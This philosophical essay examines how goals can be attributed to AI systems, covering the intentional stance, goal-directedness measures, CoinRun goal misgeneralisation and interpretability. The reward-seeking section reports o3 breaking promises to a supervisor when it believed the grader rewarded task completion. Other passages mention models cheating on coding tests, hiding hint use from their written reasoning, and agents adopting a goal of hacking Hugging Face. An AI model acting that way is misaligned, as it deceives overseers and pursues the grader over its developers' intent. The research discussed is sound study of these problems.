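You can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat too, by saying it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. Dennett allowed this, but there is little to gain from it, because anyone who knows how a thermostat works can predict it just as well. There is also little reason to say its states are about temperature, since the same switch could control the water level in a tank if it were connected to other equipment. Dennett imagined a better thermostat that could also see people shivering, listen to their complaints and order fuel. As a thermostat gains more ways of detecting cold and dealing with it, fewer rival descriptions of what its states are about will fit.

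Some people object that any goal here belongs to the householder who set the dial. *Math for AI safety* (2026) answers this kind of objection with an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They got the goal from another AI agent, not a human, so a machine's goal need not come from a person. But whether a machine has a goal is a separate question from where the goal came from, and people also pick up goals from one another.

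Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more serious objection in the comments on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay applying Dennett's idea to AI. He pointed out that people who worry about AI expect a system to do something harmful that it has never done before, and explain this by saying that it will have the wrong goal. But if having a goal just means that people have predicted the system's behaviour well by taking the intentional stance, the explanation fails, because the successful predictions all concern familiar conditions and give no reason to expect the system to keep acting the same way in new ones.

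jbkjr replied that we can require a description of a system's goals to predict its behaviour in new conditions too, and that finding such a description takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. Shah agreed. The reply seems right, but it gives Shah most of what he wanted. Someone who has watched a chess program win a thousand games may predict it by supposing that it wants to win. If its programmers told it to lose to children, the prediction will fail the first time a child sits down, and nothing in the thousand games gave any warning.

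### One behaviour, many goals

Knowing what a system would do in every possible situation is not enough to work out its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this by splitting an agent into two parts. A reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the agent values it. A planner *p*, which includes all the agent's skill, bias and stupidity, turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees this behaviour, called the policy *π*. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

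Imagine a robot at a fork in a path. There is a coin on the left and nothing on the right, and the robot goes left. At least two accounts fit:

| | Competent seeker | Incompetent avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Value of going left, to the coin | 1 | −1 |
| Value of going right | 0 | 0 |
| Planner | picks the highest value | picks the lowest value |
| What the robot does | goes left | goes left |

Moving the coin to the right doesn't distinguish the two robots, because both would then go right. In general, for any planner *p* there is an opposite planner −*p* that treats every reward as its negative. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the two reversals cancel out. A third account fits the same behaviour, in which the robot values nothing and its planner sends it towards coins regardless.

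Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest account doesn't help to identify an agent's goals. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. A program needs very little extra code to reverse both a planner and a reward function, so the avoider is about as simple as the seeker. Accounts like the third one, on which the agent has no real goals, are among the simplest. For humans, they are simpler than any realistic account, which would have to list many biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that anyone who infers goals from behaviour has to assume something about how rational the agent is, and that the behaviour can't supply this assumption.

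A functionalist can explain why it is hard to take seriously the idea that a robot wants to avoid a coin but is so incompetent that it always goes to it. On Stalnaker's definition of desire in terms of action, a robot that can see the coin and goes to it every time wants the coin, whatever sign its programmers put in front of the number. But the definition doesn't remove the ambiguity for an agent that is only partly irrational. A smoker who keeps buying cigarettes while trying to give up may want the cigarettes, or may want not to smoke and be bad at quitting.

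On both accounts in the table, the robot's behaviour depends on the coin, so an observer can learn that the coin is the object of the robot's mental state. The accounts differ on whether the robot is for or against the coin, a difference Brentano called one of mode.

### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. They ask how much better one can predict a system by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. Their simplest example is a mouse that sees cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has three steps:

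1. Give getting the cheese a value of 1 and missing it a value of −1.
2. Suppose that the mouse chooses each direction with a probability proportional to *e*^(*β* × value), where *β* measures how reliably it pursues the cheese. The best fit is *β* = ln 2, which predicts the cheese with a probability of 0.8.
3. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the mouse did, and subtract the same figure for a random guess.

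The result is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions, and a mouse that wanders at random scores 0.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the hypothesis that it avoids cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention a possible correction that would give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. The correction would label this mouse an avoider, but only by assuming that the mouse is competent. Like the robot's behaviour in the previous example, the basic measure shows how far the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, but not whether its goal is to reach the cheese or avoid it.

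The measure can also pick out the wrong object. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues gave an agent a reward for reaching any of several squares on a grid. The best way to earn it was to go to the nearest square, so a search for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour favoured reaching that square alone. Similarly, if the mouse can get the cheese only by standing in a certain place, it will score at least as high for wanting to stand there as for wanting cheese. Any system that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Researchers have to decide which possible objects to consider before they measure anything, as they do when they ask whether a frog is after flies or small dark things.

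Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) make this their main objection in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or even cream cheese? Does it want to eat the cheese now, have it for later, or just stop being hungry? They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. They are right about the score, but the conclusion seems too strong, because an experimenter could answer most of these questions by swapping the cheese, feeding the mouse beforehand or delaying the meal. There will always be more questions about exactly what the mouse wants, but that doesn't make its goal subjective, just as a coastline's shape is objective even though we can always ask about it in finer detail.

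They also point out that the measure runs together how much a system pursues a goal and how able it is to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing a model's score on a task with the best score it could get by using all its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best possible score with its abilities − random score)

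One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong readings. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could measure a single block when that was its only job, and used the result to predict how tall a tower it could build. Of the eight models tested in spring 2025, most scored below 1, meaning they did worse than predicted, often because they took too few measurements. Urging them to try harder helped only a little. A clumsy system can still count as fully goal-directed on this measure, which seems right. But the researchers chose the goal and told the models what it was, so this method can't be used to discover a goal that nobody suspected.

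A system can also fail because it has false beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square on a grid. They trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to reconstruct the map the model seemed to be using. The probe recovered a rough map, with the goal in about the right place. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal on many of these moves while mistaken about where things were.

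The figure should be treated with some caution because the model had only four possible moves, so some wrong moves would fit a blurred map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed one. When the researchers directly altered the activity in a single layer of the network, the model's moves did not change.

In another version, Arghal and colleagues put a key on a grid that had no door. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned from text about games that keys are worth having. If so, its behaviour depended on something besides the goal it had been given.

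### Moving the coin

If a system might have either of two goals, researchers can put it in a situation where the goals call for different actions. The best-known example is an agent that Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained in 2022 to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level, although it had been rewarded only for getting the coin.

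*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls training of this kind ambiguous between goals and shows that it can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal without losing competence. CoinRun also illustrates Shah's objection well, because anyone who assumed that the agent wanted the coin would have predicted its behavior correctly throughout training.

Moving the coin shows that the agent wasn't trying to reach the coin, but it doesn't show that the agent was trying to reach the right-hand edge. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end, or just have learned to keep running right. Outcome devaluation experiments in rats have the same limit.

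The same method is harder to use on a language model. During training, an automatic grader scores the model's answers, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model might end up trying to do what its developers want, or trying to get high scores from the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model with either goal behaves the same way. Researchers can't simply tell the model that the grader rewards something else, because a capable model may not believe them or may realise it is being tested.

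Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed by training two copies of it on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no described behavior to imitate. If the copies then write code differently, each using the style it believes the grader prefers, they are following the grader rather than the users.

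An earlier version of the experiment, with documents about only one party's preferences, had failed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it. Giving two parties conflicting preferences rules out this explanation. The team then tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method usually identified the right party, though in three of the four tests the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

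They applied the method to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3 model, from a run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader's preferences more and more as training went on, while its choices between the other parties changed much less. The most striking results came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 attempts for each figure:

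| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite, so the late model usually did what it thought the grader wanted rather than what it thought its developers wanted. Before it read any documents, the model had broken its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. That information therefore changed little, while learning that the grader rewards honesty made the model keep its word.

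Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In one test of coding style, cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

This is good evidence that the late o3 model's behaviour depended on what it believed about the grader. But the o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and training on invented documents may have had other effects. The researchers also compared only the parties they thought to include. And the method can't show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

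Distinguishing goals by their objects works well here, because two models may write the same code and keep the same promises, and differ only in whose approval they seek. But the experiment assumes that some of the model's states are beliefs. Højmark and colleagues required the model to act on what it had learned from the documents, not just repeat it, so they identified beliefs by their functional role before they could ask what the goal was directed at.

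### Attitudes inside the machine

In these experiments, researchers tested goals they already had in mind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes looking inside an AI system and listing its beliefs and goals as they occur. He calls the list a thought log. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move.

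Researchers can already find some of the concepts active in a neural network. Chalmers argues that this isn't enough, because a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. The system's attitude to a proposition also matters. A system that represents that a war breaks out might believe this, have it as a goal or only be supposing it. Chalmers therefore wants a log of a system's mental states to record attitudes as well as contents.

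Pearce could reply that a complete list of contents would include the attitudes, because a goal would appear as a representation of war as rewarding. But researchers would still need a way to tell which patterns of activity represent something as rewarding, and they would probably look for the ones that steer the system towards it.

David Lewis posed a similar problem in 1974, asking how someone who knew every physical fact about a man called Karl could work out what Karl believes and desires. Nobody will ever know that much about a person, but engineers can know nearly everything about the computations in an AI system. They lack a complete theory for working out beliefs and goals from those computations. Chalmers finds two main principles in philosophers' theories. Under the first, which concerns information, a state represents cats if it normally occurs when cats are present. Under the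 second, which concerns use, a state represents cats if it makes the system talk about cats or seek them out.

Arghal and colleagues found information about the grid with their probe, but they had little success in changing the model's moves, so there is less evidence that the model used the information in that form. Kenneth Li and colleagues had more success in 2023 with a network trained on the board game Othello. They used a probe to read the state of the board from the network's activity, and when they altered that activity to change the colour of a piece, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

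Other researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then advised visitors to fly to Rome to see the tower, but did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers takes this as a sign that such editing doesn't reveal a robust representation of the fact. He also notes that the method deals only with something like belief and has not yet been extended to goals.

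His simplest example shows that a method for finding goals would have to tell a goal from a representation even when the two have the same content. A thermostat may represent that the temperature is 60 degrees while aiming at 70. Once the room reaches 70, the representation and the goal match, so you can't tell from the content which is the goal. An engineer can still tell them apart by opening a window, which changes the thermometer's reading but not the dial setting.

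### What language models report about themselves

Language models readily produce statements about what they believe and want, but they learned from human writing and could produce such statements whatever was going on inside them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model's apparent introspection is often an illusion, and tests for introspection by concept injection. The experimenter finds the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, adds it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asks whether the model notices anything unusual. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in some trials the model named the concept sensibly. When the injected pattern was for text in capital letters, the model mentioned an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

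The effect can be very hard to see. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes similar tests on a smaller model that anyone can download. When the experimenters asked the model whether they had injected a concept, an injection raised the probability of a "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. Better prompts greatly improved detection, so the plain question had revealed only a small part of what the model could report.

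Other evidence is mixed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in imaginary situations, and the results suggest that it had information about itself that its behaviour alone would not provide. Song and colleagues compared models' answers about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. In another study, researchers hid hints about the right answers in the questions. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

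These experiments test whether a model can report a concept, a probability or an influence on its answer, but not whether it can tell a belief from a goal. The evidence about people had the same gap, but it might be easier to fill in machines. Researchers could train one copy of a model to expect an outcome and another to pursue it, check by experiment that the training had worked, and then ask each copy whether it was expecting the outcome or pursuing it.

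### Treating everything as a thought

Around 2018 Gordon Worley, who works on AI alignment, proposed treating beliefs, actions and outcomes as the same kind of thing. He started from an awkward feature of decision theory, which ranks an agent's options. These can be actions, outcomes or beliefs, and comparing them means converting them to one kind, for instance by treating holding a belief as an action. Worley counted them all as objects of thought, or *noemata*. An agent's values are then a rough ordering of its thoughts. Very roughly, an AI is aligned with humanity if it orders its thoughts the way it believes humanity orders them, and if humanity can tell that it does.

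The proposal makes it easy to describe some real preferences, since people care about what they believe as well as what happens. A farmer may prefer not to hear the forecast, for example. But a common type can hide the differences that somebody sorting mental states wants to explain, because one ordering can't rank thoughts both by how welcome they are and by how firmly they are accepted. A farmer with hay in the field may be sure that it will rain and hate the thought. Rain then ranks near the bottom by how welcome it is and near the top by how firmly the farmer accepts it.

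Worley could answer that a thought has three parts, a subject, an experience and an object, so believing it will rain and dreading it are different thoughts. But they then differ in the experience, which other philosophers call the attitude. In fairness, Worley was trying to state the alignment problem in general terms, not to explain how belief differs from desire.

Worley's later *Deconfusing Human Values Research Agenda v1* (2020) distinguishes states by their role in producing behaviour. Values are the inputs to decision-making, and preferences are mostly patterns an observer finds in the resulting actions. Worley therefore doubted that anyone could safely infer an AI's values from its behaviour. One reader replied that people judge their friends using both behaviour and a good deal of knowledge about how humans work. Researchers could similarly use what they know about an AI's training.

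### Goals without feelings

Worley also assumed that any sufficiently general AI would be conscious. This is a weak claim under his definition, which says that a thing is conscious if it experiences itself experiencing itself, and which counts almost any interaction as "experience". He accepted that this makes everything conscious to some degree. If "conscious" has its more usual meaning, that there is something it is like to be the machine, the assumption needs an argument that his definition doesn't provide.

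The experiments don't depend on machines having feelings. Chalmers uses words such as "goal" and "model" partly because people who disagree about whether AI systems have minds can still agree that a thermostat has a goal. If only creatures with feelings can really *want* anything, the late o3 model may not have wanted the grader's approval, but researchers would still have to change its beliefs about the grader to predict when it would break a promise.

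A model's reports about itself don't settle whether it feels anything. A mechanism that detects a concept injected into the model and names it could work without any feeling, like the monitoring mechanism that Nichols and Stich proposed for people. Galen Strawson imagined weather watchers, beings that care whether the sun comes out but can do nothing about it. A chess program may be the opposite case, since it can do a lot to win but may not care whether it does.
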